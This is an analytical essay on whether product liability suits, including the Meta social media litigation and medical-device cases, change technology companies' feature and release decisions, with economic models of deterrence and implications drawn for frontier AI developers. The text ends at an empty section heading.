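# Do lawsuits restrain technology companies' product and release decisions? The record and what it implies for frontier AI

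## Product liability and the decisions it might change

Product liability is the law under which the maker or seller of a product pays for injuries that a defect in the product causes. It also gives companies a reason to prevent those injuries, an effect called deterrence. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. Most cases in the twentieth century involved cars, drugs and machinery. In the 2020s people have also sued over social media apps, driver-assistance software and chatbots, and some writers on AI policy now hope that the threat of large damages will restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on whether lawsuits have so far changed what technology companies build and when they release it, which can be checked.

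### What a plaintiff must prove

Most courts sort product defects into the three types used in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, such as a cracked brake line in one car. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. The third type is a failure to warn, which means the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it.

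Claims in these categories are judged under one of two standards. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it took care. Manufacturing defects attract strict liability almost everywhere. Courts often use the same label for design and warning claims, but the test they apply is much like negligence, because a jury can hardly call a design defective without asking what a sensible designer would have done instead. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter from the legal-education publisher CALI, describes this requirement as controversial, partly because an alternative design could instead be treated as one piece of evidence among others.

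This legal dispute affects what a suit can achieve. A plaintiff who has to describe a better design will usually describe a better feature, such as a social media feed that ends or a car that checks whether the driver is watching the road. The test is less suited to the argument that a company should not have sold the product at all, or should have waited a year.

The plaintiff must also show that there was an injury and that the defect caused it. Open Casebook, a collection of free teaching texts, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop. The crash damaged the shop, but nobody had reason to think the car had malfunctioned, so the rules on defective products did not help the shop's owners. Causation is much harder to prove for a mental illness or a suicide than for an injury from a failed brake.

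A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. The jury can add punitive damages to punish the company if it behaved badly enough, though carelessness alone normally isn't sufficient. Internal documents matter most to the decision on punitive damages, since they can show that the company knew of a danger and went ahead.

State attorneys general can instead sue under consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and they typically do not have to prove that the product made a particular child ill. Massachusetts sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on this basis in October 2023. In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, summarized the complaint as alleging that Meta had designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children, misled the public about the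 app's safety, and falsely claimed to keep out children under thirteen. The state also claimed public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or safety of the community.

State and private suits also differ in their remedies. The usual remedy in a private injury suit is money, and the company then decides whether changing the product costs less than paying the next plaintiff. A state can ask the judge to order the company to change the product. It can also seek civil penalties or, in a nuisance case, an abatement order, which requires the company to end the harm or pay for ending it.

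### How a mass dispute runs, and why it takes years

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that it should win even if every alleged fact is true. If the motion fails, the case moves to discovery, in which each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. A trial and then an appeal can follow, but the parties usually settle before the process ends.

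When many people sue over the same product in federal courts, a panel of seven judges can send all the suits to one judge for discovery and other pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation (JD Supra, *MDLs and Bellwether Trials*). Under the statute, the cases return to their home courts for trial, but many judges who receive these cases hold bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Beisner, Miller and colleagues (2020), writing for the legal-reform institute of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, saw this as expanding a role that Congress had limited to pretrial matters.

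The federal litigation over social media and adolescents included some 2,400 suits by August 2026, and the first school-district trials were not due until February 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has overseen the litigation in Oakland, California, since 2022. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists the five tracks she divided it into: priority injury claims by individuals, the attorneys general's claims together with three related individual ones, the remaining individual claims, claims by school districts and local governments, and claims against Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally. Other suits are in state courts, and one of them produced the first big injury verdict, in Los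 Angeles in March 2026. By June Meta was asking the trial judge to throw that verdict out, as reported in Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Appeals add time even when they decide little. Meta appealed in 2024 against rulings that had let many of the claims proceed. The Ninth Circuit heard argument in January 2026 and dismissed the appeal in August, holding that Meta must wait for a final judgment. The rule is reasonable because, as the privacy group EPIC points out, a party that could appeal each ruling separately could stretch a case out indefinitely. But it leaves the biggest legal question in the litigation open until after a trial, and a company that wants certainty sooner has to settle.

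Parties settling mass disputes generally aim to end the whole litigation, as Rave and McGovern (2021) observe in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model of Multidistrict Litigation*, but they don't always succeed. Nearly all the states settled with Meta in August 2026, in the second week of a bellwether trial involving four of them, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The settlement was a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, reported from the filed documents that the settlement did not end the private suits or those brought by school districts.

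The Massachusetts case against Meta gives a fair idea of how long legal action can take to change a product. The state attorney general's office began investigating in 2021, according to its *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). It sued in 2023, and the state's high court ruled on the motion to dismiss in April 2026. A judge then scheduled trial for May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*. The case settled before trial, and the settlement gave Meta four to six months to make most changes to teenagers' accounts and a year to add age checks. Even with an early settlement, about five years passed between the start of the investigation and the first obligation to change the product, and an app goes through many versions in that time.

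### Why technology companies faced few such suits

For about two decades, the main obstacle to product liability suits against online services was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996, after two defamation cases had left services that moderated content worse off than those that did not. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not edit the material it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, which removed some offensive posts, as the publisher of the posts it had missed. Section 230 removed this disadvantage by barring courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

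Judges read Section 230 broadly, and plaintiffs could not avoid it by calling an app a defective product. The Massachusetts court listed claims that had failed. A man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him on the dating app Grindr lost, and so did victims of Hamas attacks who blamed Facebook's recommendation algorithm. A claim also failed against a site whose algorithm had connected a heroin user with the person who supplied the fatal dose. In each case the plaintiff criticized the design, but the harm came from what another user had written or sent.

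Other doctrines also helped the industry. Product liability law developed around tangible goods, and the Restatement states that services are not products. Companies could present software, especially online software, as a service or as information. Most software failures also meant lost money, data or time rather than harm to people's health, and tort law largely leaves purely financial losses to contract, which for software means terms the company wrote. Claims over addiction, self-harm, suicide or a car that steers into a barrier avoid the limit on financial losses, though companies may still dispute whether the software is a product.

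Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by separating claims about a company's own design from claims about its users' posts. The federal appeals court in California drew this distinction in 2021 in *Lemmon v. Snap*, an important case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Massachusetts's high court went further in April 2026. It reasoned that Congress had borrowed the word "publisher" from defamation law, where liability requires both that the defendant passed information on and that the content of that information did the harm. Under that reading, Section 230 bars a claim only if it contains both elements.

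The state had challenged four groups of features:

- a high volume of notifications, of about forty types under the default settings
- infinite scroll and autoplay, which supply posts without end
- stories and live videos that vanish, which play on the fear of missing out
- rewards at unpredictable intervals, including an allegedly deliberate delay before a refreshed feed appears

All of these features control how Instagram publishes posts, so the first element was present. The second was missing, because the state alleged that the features themselves kept children on the app, regardless of what the posts contained. The court called the claim "indifferent as to the content published." The deception claims survived because they concerned Meta's own statements.

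Meta argues, with some force, that the features cannot hook anyone without posts to show. The Massachusetts judges answered that a feature can need content to work without its harm coming from any particular content. Other courts draw the line elsewhere. Judge Gonzalez Rogers assessed the features one by one and found that Section 230 barred some of the claims about them. The Massachusetts court considered her reasoning and found it unpersuasive. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, complained that the Massachusetts decision "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the statute in that state. The attorney general's office called the decision the first of its kind. That seems overstated, since Nevada's supreme court relied on its own 2025 decision about TikTok to reach a similar result against Meta, according to Meta's *Application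 for Extension of Time* (2026). In August 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review the Massachusetts ruling, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026).

The Massachusetts court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it took the state's allegations as true. It decided that a state may try to prove that Instagram is addictive and that Meta lied, but it did not find that either claim is true. Its reasoning also bears on chatbots, because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. To use that protection, a chatbot's maker would have to argue that someone else provided the text its own model composed.

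### Which decisions, and how to tell why they changed

"Lawsuits changed the product" can mean several things, and they are worth keeping apart:

- The company changes a feature and keeps selling the product, for instance by switching autoplay off for teenagers.
- It adds a warning or an age limit.
- It withdraws a product, altogether or from one place or group of users.
- It delays a release beyond the date it had planned.
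- It slows its release cadence, bringing out new products or models less often.

Changing a feature or adding a warning usually costs a company much less than the other three. Such a change may be all that matters to a parent worried about an app's effect on a child, but someone who wants liability to slow the development of frontier AI would count a year of new parental controls as almost nothing if no launch was delayed. The other three outcomes are also harder to observe. Anyone can see a new age limit, but companies seldom publish the launch date they had in mind, and a product that lawyers stopped at the planning stage may leave no public trace. The public record therefore probably overstates how much of the effect of lawsuits consists of feature changes.

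Attribution is also difficult, because a change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. If Instagram's autoplay works differently for American teenagers in 2027, the settlement could be the reason, since it requires Meta to let them turn autoplay off. But PPC Land also notes that in July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design that named autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications. Massachusetts legislators were negotiating a bill on children's use of social media when the state settled. Bad publicity can also lead to both a lawsuit and a redesign without either causing the other, and some redesigns were already on the company's schedule.

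Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If a company changes a product within days of a complaint, after years of inaction, that suggests a link, especially if the change addresses the exact defect alleged. But companies also act in anticipation of legal outcomes. Meta and the states negotiated for more than two years before they settled, so a change Meta made in 2025 could have been a response to the suit even though there was no ruling or verdict around that time.

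A comparison group gives better evidence, because if the threat of suits drives a change, companies or places exposed to it should change more than similar ones that are not. Researchers often measure this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group. If sued companies cut risky features by 30 percent and comparable companies cut them by 20 percent over the same period, the estimated effect of the suits is ten percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An unexposed group can also be hard to find in an industry with five or six large companies, since the same verdicts can influence all of them.

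Internal documents can directly settle whether legal risk delayed a launch, if an executive wrote down that it did. But these documents mostly become public through discovery, so most come from companies that were sued, and lawyers chose which ones to show the jury.

A court order has to be compared with what the company was already doing, even though it seems to be the strongest evidence because it names the change and sets a deadline. The 2026 settlement requires Meta to put teenagers into private accounts by default, which Instagram had announced for its teen accounts in 2024. The effect of a provision like that is to stop Meta from going back.

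## What economic theory predicts about lawsuits and release decisions

Economists treat safety as something a company buys. The company can spend money on testing, a better design or a later release, and each extra dollar makes an accident a little less likely. Liability law makes accidents more expensive for the company, which gives it a reason to spend more on preventing them. Economists can use this model to estimate how large a legal threat must be before a company changes a feature, and how much larger before it holds back a launch.

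### How much care a company takes

A standard version of the model appears in work by Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)L

The company should keep spending on care until another dollar would lower the expected loss, p(x)L, by only a dollar.

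Suppose a product could cause an accident with a loss of $100 million. Without safety testing, the chance of an accident is 5 percent, so the expected loss is $5 million. One round of testing costs $1 million and lowers the chance to 2 percent. A second round costs another $1 million and lowers it to 1.5 percent. The first round reduces the expected loss by $3 million and the second by only $500,000, so a company that had to pay for the whole loss would buy only the first.

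Judge Learned Hand gave courts a version of this test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, a company owes a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. For a single precaution, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. The first round of testing passes easily, since $1 million is less than 3 percent of $100 million, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. Skipping the second round would not be negligent.

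Strict liability and negligence both lead the company to buy one round of testing, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to launch. Suppose the company would earn $2 million from a product before paying for testing and accidents. Proper testing costs $1 million and still leaves $2 million in expected harm, so the product costs society $3 million and should stay off the market. Under strict liability, the company bears both costs and drops the product. Under negligence, a company that has tested properly owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it launches and makes a $1 million profit. Shavell points out that this happens even when the company could afford to pay for all the harm.

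Most design claims work much like negligence claims, so the model gives a second reason to expect lawsuits to change features more often than launches. The exception is a delay to run a particular test, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have run it before the launch.

### From harm done to money paid

A company responds to what it expects to pay, which can be far less than the harm it causes. For one possible accident, the expected liability in today's money is about

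E = p × s × w × D ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance of the accident, s is the chance that the victims sue, and w is the chance that they win or get a settlement. D is the damages the company would actually pay, r is its yearly discount rate for future costs, and T is the number of years until payment. The company also pays its own lawyers, even when it wins, so its full expected cost is somewhat higher.

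These factors multiply, so if half the victims sue and 40 percent of those collect, the company pays for one injury in five. Payment also comes late. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites a study of medical malpractice claims that found an average of five years between the injury and the closing of the claim. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar due in five years costs a company 62 cents today. With a one-in-five chance of paying, the company's expected cost is about 12 cents per dollar of harm. Some courts add interest for the years before judgment, which offsets part of the discount.

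### What would make a month's delay worthwhile

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $5.5 billion every 30 days. Suppose a company of this size held back a new model for 30 days. Most of the $5.5 billion would still arrive, because customers would keep paying for the older models. If the company lost 5 percent of it, the delay would cost about $280 million.

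The 5 percent is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so a 1 percent loss would cost about $55 million and a 20 percent loss about $1.1 billion. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, since a company that sells less needs less computing power. But some customers who leave during the delay might never come back.

The delay pays for itself if it lowers expected liability by at least $280 million. The table shows the reduction in expected damages this requires, before adjusting for victims who don't collect or for late payment. The table assumes a 10 percent discount rate.

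| Chance that an injury leads to payment | Paid at once | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $280 million | $450 million | $730 million |
| 1 in 2 | $560 million | $900 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 5 | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $2.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.3 billion |

If the company has a one-in-five chance of paying and would pay five years later, delaying the release has to prevent harm worth $2.3 billion in expected damages. That could mean preventing 2,300 injuries at $1 million each, or cutting the chance of a $230 billion disaster by one percentage point, though no company would expect to pay a judgment of that size in full.

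A new parental control is much easier to justify. If it costs $5 million (again an assumption), with the same odds and the same wait, it has to prevent only about 40 injuries at $1 million each to pay for itself. A legal threat can therefore be strong enough to change many features without changing any release date. A company that expected several thousand good claims from an early launch would still have reason to delay it.

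### Why the threat can be too weak or too strong

Companies escape some lawsuits because victims never find out what harmed them or have losses too small to interest a lawyer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from insolvency, which earlier writers had often treated as the same thing. Larger awards can solve only the first problem. If a company pays for one injury in five, awards five times as large would restore its incentive to take care, but a larger award changes nothing if the company has already run out of money. Punitive damages could in principle supply the extra amount, but juries award them for bad conduct, which is only loosely related to the odds of escaping a suit.

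A company that can't pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The effect on care depends on the legal rule. Suppose the company with the invented product can pay only $30 million of the $100 million loss. Under strict liability, skipping the test costs it 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million. Testing costs $1 million plus 2 percent of $30 million, or $1.6 million, so the company skips the test. Under negligence, testing frees the company from liability, so testing costs only $1 million while skipping the test still costs $1.5 million, and the company runs the test. Negligence therefore gives a company that can't pay in full a stronger incentive to take care, although it still lets the company launch too readily.

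Insurance doesn't solve this by itself. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full coverage, because much of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Legislators can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is and to weaken it when they can't. Either requirement can also shut out small companies whose products would be worth having. Frontier AI developers have far more money than small companies, so whether they are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster one has in mind. The prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect to a lack of assets, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance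 business.)

Liability also matters more when the victims aren't the company's customers. A company that injures its own customers can expect to lose sales, but one that injures strangers may not, so the market gives it less reason to prevent the harm. A pizza parlor loses business if its pizzas poison people, Polinsky and Shavell observe, and probably doesn't if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the people harmed will not be the developer's customers. They may also have trouble finding out which model the criminals used, so lawsuits could be least likely in the cases where their incentive is most needed.

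Competition makes delay more expensive for a company. Suppose $200 million of the $280 million lost in a 30-day delay is business that goes to rivals. Those customers still get a product, so society loses much less than the company does, but the company weighs the full $280 million. Trout includes first-mover advantages among the distortions that can push care away from the efficient level. The delay may not prevent the harm if a rival releases a similar model that month. A law that threatens every competitor equally should affect release dates more than a suit against one of them, because it gives each company less reason to fear that the others will release while it waits.

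Legal error can lead companies to take too little care or too much. If courts often blame careful companies and excuse careless ones, care saves a company less money, so it will take less care. If a company doesn't know where a court will draw the line, it may do more than the Hand formula requires. In the testing example, it might pay $1 million for the second round, which prevents only half a million dollars of harm. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find new products harder to assess than familiar ones, and that a product that is safer overall may still pose a new kind of risk. If courts are harder on new risks than on old ones, liability will keep some safer products off the market. Liability can also deter too much because a company pays for the injuries its product causes but usually collects only part of the product's benefit.

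Liability can even discourage a company from studying its own products. Suppose a company suspects that a feature harms some users and expects to pay $20 million in damages if it never investigates. If a study confirmed the harm, the company could either fix the feature for $30 million or leave it unchanged and expect to pay $60 million, because plaintiffs would obtain the study in discovery and a jury might add punitive damages. Both options cost more than not investigating, so the company is better off without the study, even if the study is free. If the fix cost only $10 million, investigating would be worthwhile.

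The law partly corrects for the incentive to avoid studying harms, since ignorance is no defense to strict liability or to a claim over a danger the company should have known about. But plaintiffs may struggle to prove what a company should have known when only the company has the data, and under either rule an internal study can help them prove causation. Critics have accused Meta of halting research into its apps' effects on users, the kind of conduct the theory predicts. The incentive is strongest when a harm is hard for outsiders to detect. If doctors or journalists are likely to discover it anyway, ignorance only postpones the cost and lets more claims build up.

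### Lawsuits compared with safety rules

Since liability has all these weaknesses, one might prefer to have a regulator set the rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches on four points:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the public authority
- whether the company could pay for the harm in full
- whether it might escape being sued
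- what each system costs to run

Liability often has the advantage on knowledge, because a company usually understands its own product better than an official does, and liability leaves it free to choose the cheapest precaution. This advantage disappears if the company has avoided learning about the risk, or if a regulator can see a pattern across many companies that none of them can see alone. Regulation works better when a company would never be sued or could never pay damages, because a regulator can require the precaution anyway. Liability costs less to run, since courts have to act only when somebody has been hurt. Shavell (2012) later modeled this cost advantage for the negligence rule and argued that it allows courts to examine a company's behavior in more detail than regulators do.

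Shavell concluded that liability is suited to the ordinary accidents that make up most of tort law, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that neither tool is always better and that society generally gains from using both. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack perfect information, and companies that may escape suit or payment take too little care.

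Regulation and lawsuits also affect release decisions at different times. A regulator with the power to license a product can stop a launch directly. A damages suit comes after the injury, so it can delay a launch only if the company expects the suit and takes it seriously before releasing the product.

### Whether product liability adds anything

In 2010, Polinsky and Shavell questioned whether product liability is worth having for many widely sold products. They argued that even if courts applied the law accurately, liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already produce.

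"The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" argues that companies often have good reason to make products safe even without lawsuits, because they lose customers when their products seem dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports of sudden acceleration, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Regulators also watch popular products closely, particularly cars, drugs and aircraft. Earlier studies of small aircraft, cars and the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus found no measurable gain in safety as liability grew. Suits against the vaccine's makers rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

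The two economists weighed this small benefit against a large cost. Victims receive about 46 cents of each dollar that defendants pay in the tort system, and many victims have insurance that would cover part of their losses anyway. In a later article, they compared the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge limits to their argument. Markets respond weakly when a harm is infrequent, slow to appear or difficult to trace to a product, and regulation may be missing or captured by the industry. By those criteria, the market's response to a contaminated capsule is a poor guide to how it will respond to harm from social media, where causation is hard to prove. Polinsky and Shavell also consider the case for liability stronger when the victims have no relationship with the company.

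Two law professors, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They objected that the studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines tested whether safety improved when courts moved from negligence toward stricter liability for defects, not how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. They also thought vaccines and aircraft made poor test cases, because biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs, and an aircraft maker has to prevent crashes to have a product that works.

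Goldberg and Zipursky also doubted that one can isolate the effect of lawsuits by subtracting the effects of markets and regulators. A lawsuit can uncover documents that journalists then report and regulators act on, so part of what looks like market pressure may start in court. Markets can also be slow to respond. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. And even if liability and regulation duplicate each other, that alone is no reason to drop liability rather than regulation. Their broader argument was that lawsuits let injured people hold a manufacturer to account, which a regulator's fine does not do, and that this power is a benefit in itself.

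In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), the economists Polinsky and Shavell complained that their critics, Goldberg and Zipursky, had attacked a straw man, since the economists had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They added that Goldberg and Zipursky had ignored the system's costs and cited no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates. The complaint about costs seems fair. The lack of studies matters less, because failing to detect an effect in rough data is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

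The two sides drew different lessons from the same research on car safety. John Graham examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability was never necessary for the improvements that followed. Polinsky and Shavell emphasized that conclusion, while Goldberg and Zipursky emphasized Graham's finding that liability contributed in most cases and sometimes brought the improvement sooner. Both readings are accurate, and an earlier repair can save lives even if the company would have made it eventually.

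Accident rates are the right measure for deciding whether product liability is worth its cost, but a company can change its decisions without visibly affecting national accident figures. Interviews with executives are therefore useful evidence here, although Polinsky and Shavell set such studies aside. In a 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large firms and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did. But the executives often could not tell from the law which design to choose. A company in that position may well add warnings and keep better records before it redesigns anything.

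## Statistical studies of medical devices, aircraft and other sued industries

Interviews can show that executives thought about liability when they designed products, but not how many products it delayed. Researchers can count applications for new medical devices, because a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device that carries more than minimal risk, and the agency keeps a public record of the applications. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) matched these records with lawsuits against the same companies, making it the closest available test of whether lawsuits change release decisions. Companies facing mass litigation over a type of device became about 40 percent less likely to apply for a new device of that type in a given year.

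### New devices during a lawsuit

The study followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves, and these companies were active in 2,089 of them. The two economists found 37 multidistrict litigations over these devices, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies. Galasso and Luo (2026) have since published the study under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, but the estimates below come from the 2024 working paper.

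The study uses difference-in-differences. It measures how a company's applications in a category differ between litigation years and other years, then compares that difference with the change among companies and categories without litigation.

The sued companies applied for at least one new device in the affected category in 37 percent of years outside litigation. During litigation, the figure was about 16 percentage points lower. The study also looked for effects on competitors and on the sued companies' other business.

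| Who and where | Change in the yearly chance of a new application |
|---|---|
| Sued company, same category | 16 points lower |
| Other companies, same category | 6 points lower |
| Sued company, closely related categories | 2 points lower, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Sued company, more distant categories in the same medical specialty | 5 points higher |

Galasso and Luo describe the 6-point drop among other companies as half the 16-point drop among defendants, although it is closer to a third. The two drops may be more alike in proportion, because the defendants applied unusually often to begin with. The average across all companies and categories was 11 percent a year.

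The effect therefore reached competitors that sold the same kind of device but didn't spread further. A company sued over one kind of hip implant kept applying to sell other kinds of hip implant at about its usual rate. It applied somewhat more often to sell other orthopedic devices, perhaps because it had moved money and staff to them.

The drop in applications appeared soon after litigation began, stayed about the same size throughout, and disappeared around the second year after the litigation ended. The median litigation lasted about seven years, and the pattern was similar in shorter and longer disputes. Companies seem to have waited for the case to end. If they had only needed time to develop something safer, applications should have recovered after a few years even if the case was still going. Plaintiffs' lawyers can present a redesign as a sign that the original was defective, and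 people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worry about this. Plaintiffs won court findings and damages in only about 8 percent of the litigations, so defeat in court doesn't explain the drop.

Liability does delay releases here, as some people hope it will for frontier AI. But the company is holding back the replacement, not the product that people are suing over, partly because of what a jury might infer from a new design. If the new design is safer, seven years is a long time for patients to wait for it.

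Patenting in the affected fields rose during litigation, so research didn't slow down. The share of patents that mentioned safety or failures grew by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 6.6 percent. Devices introduced during litigation later drew fewer reports of injury and death. The share of all reported problems that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for these devices, and the improvement was larger for devices introduced after the litigation ended.

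The safety results are encouraging but weak. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate an injury rate. Doctors may have avoided using a controversial type of device on their sickest patients. A company that files fewer applications may also drop its weakest candidates, which would improve the average without making any device safer.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the delay

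A device with serious problems attracts lawsuits, and the same problems could discourage its maker from launching similar devices. Galasso and Luo's result held when they controlled for injury reports and recalls. When they compared each device only with the most technologically similar ones, the estimated drop shrank from 16 points to about 10 and was only marginally significant.

They also looked for events that changed the chance of a lawsuit without changing the device. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of malfunctions and injuries to a database that the public could not see. About 5.8 million reports went into it. Only reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, so two equally troublesome devices could face different odds of a lawsuit.

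The second event was the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices then fell relative to that over other high-risk devices.

Both comparisons again linked lawsuits to fewer new products. They are evidence that the effect is negative but not of how large it is, because the estimated drops range from 109 to 353 percentage points, and a probability can't fall by more than 100.

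Before the 2008 decision, litigation over the strictly reviewed devices was associated with a 12-percentage-point drop in the chance of a new application, but afterwards the drop disappeared. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits relied more on claims of manufacturing errors, which give a company little reason to hold back a new design. If so, design-defect claims are the ones that delay releases. However, the later estimate is imprecise, and a drop as large as the earlier one is just within its margin of error.

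Even if the causal claim is right, it covers a limited kind of decision. Nearly all new-device applications in the FDA's records use a simplified route for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the study mostly measures new versions of familiar devices. It also measures only reactions to filed lawsuits, so it would miss a company's decision years earlier to abandon a device for fear of being sued.

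### When the supplier faces the risk

Lawsuits can do more damage to innovation when they reach a company that earns almost nothing from the product. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied one such case, in which suits against raw-material makers reduced innovation among their customers. A draft, Galasso and Luo (2019), gives the numbers in more detail.

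In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the implants until many of the devices began to break apart in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sought compensation from DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. About 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont.

DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars.

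Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. To avoid such suits, DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why the harm fell on the customers. In the model, a supplier sells the same material to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. If the expected legal cost of a sale to the risky market is modest, the supplier can raise its price there. Once that cost exceeds the most any customer there would pay, the supplier leaves that market. Implants accounted for a tiny fraction of DuPont's polymer sales, so it lost almost nothing by leaving, while the implant makers lost a material they could not easily replace.

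The study compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because their own failures could explain a decline in patenting. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. DuPont and the other polymer makers patented as much as before.

Patenting by American implant makers fell even relative to that of foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This is good evidence that the shortage of materials mattered. Patients' fear of implants in general, or implant makers' fear of suits against themselves, should have affected both groups about equally, because foreign companies selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts. FDA approvals of new implants declined too, so the effect was not confined to patents.

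Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. It never rose above its normal level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That estimate does not subtract any harm the devices would have caused.

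The two device studies seem to conflict on how far a lawsuit's effects spread. In the later study, the damage stayed within a narrow category, while in the earlier one it reached makers of heart valves and pacemakers who had nothing to do with jaw implants. The likely reason is that the defendants had different amounts at stake. A device maker depends on device sales and has good reason to stay in the market during a lawsuit, whereas DuPont could leave at almost no cost.

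Galasso and Luo mention that the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, because the harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small companies that might go bankrupt. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products is in a position somewhat like DuPont's. It might respond to lawsuits by refusing customers in medicine or other risky fields while releasing new models on the same schedule.

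### The threat of suits and research spending

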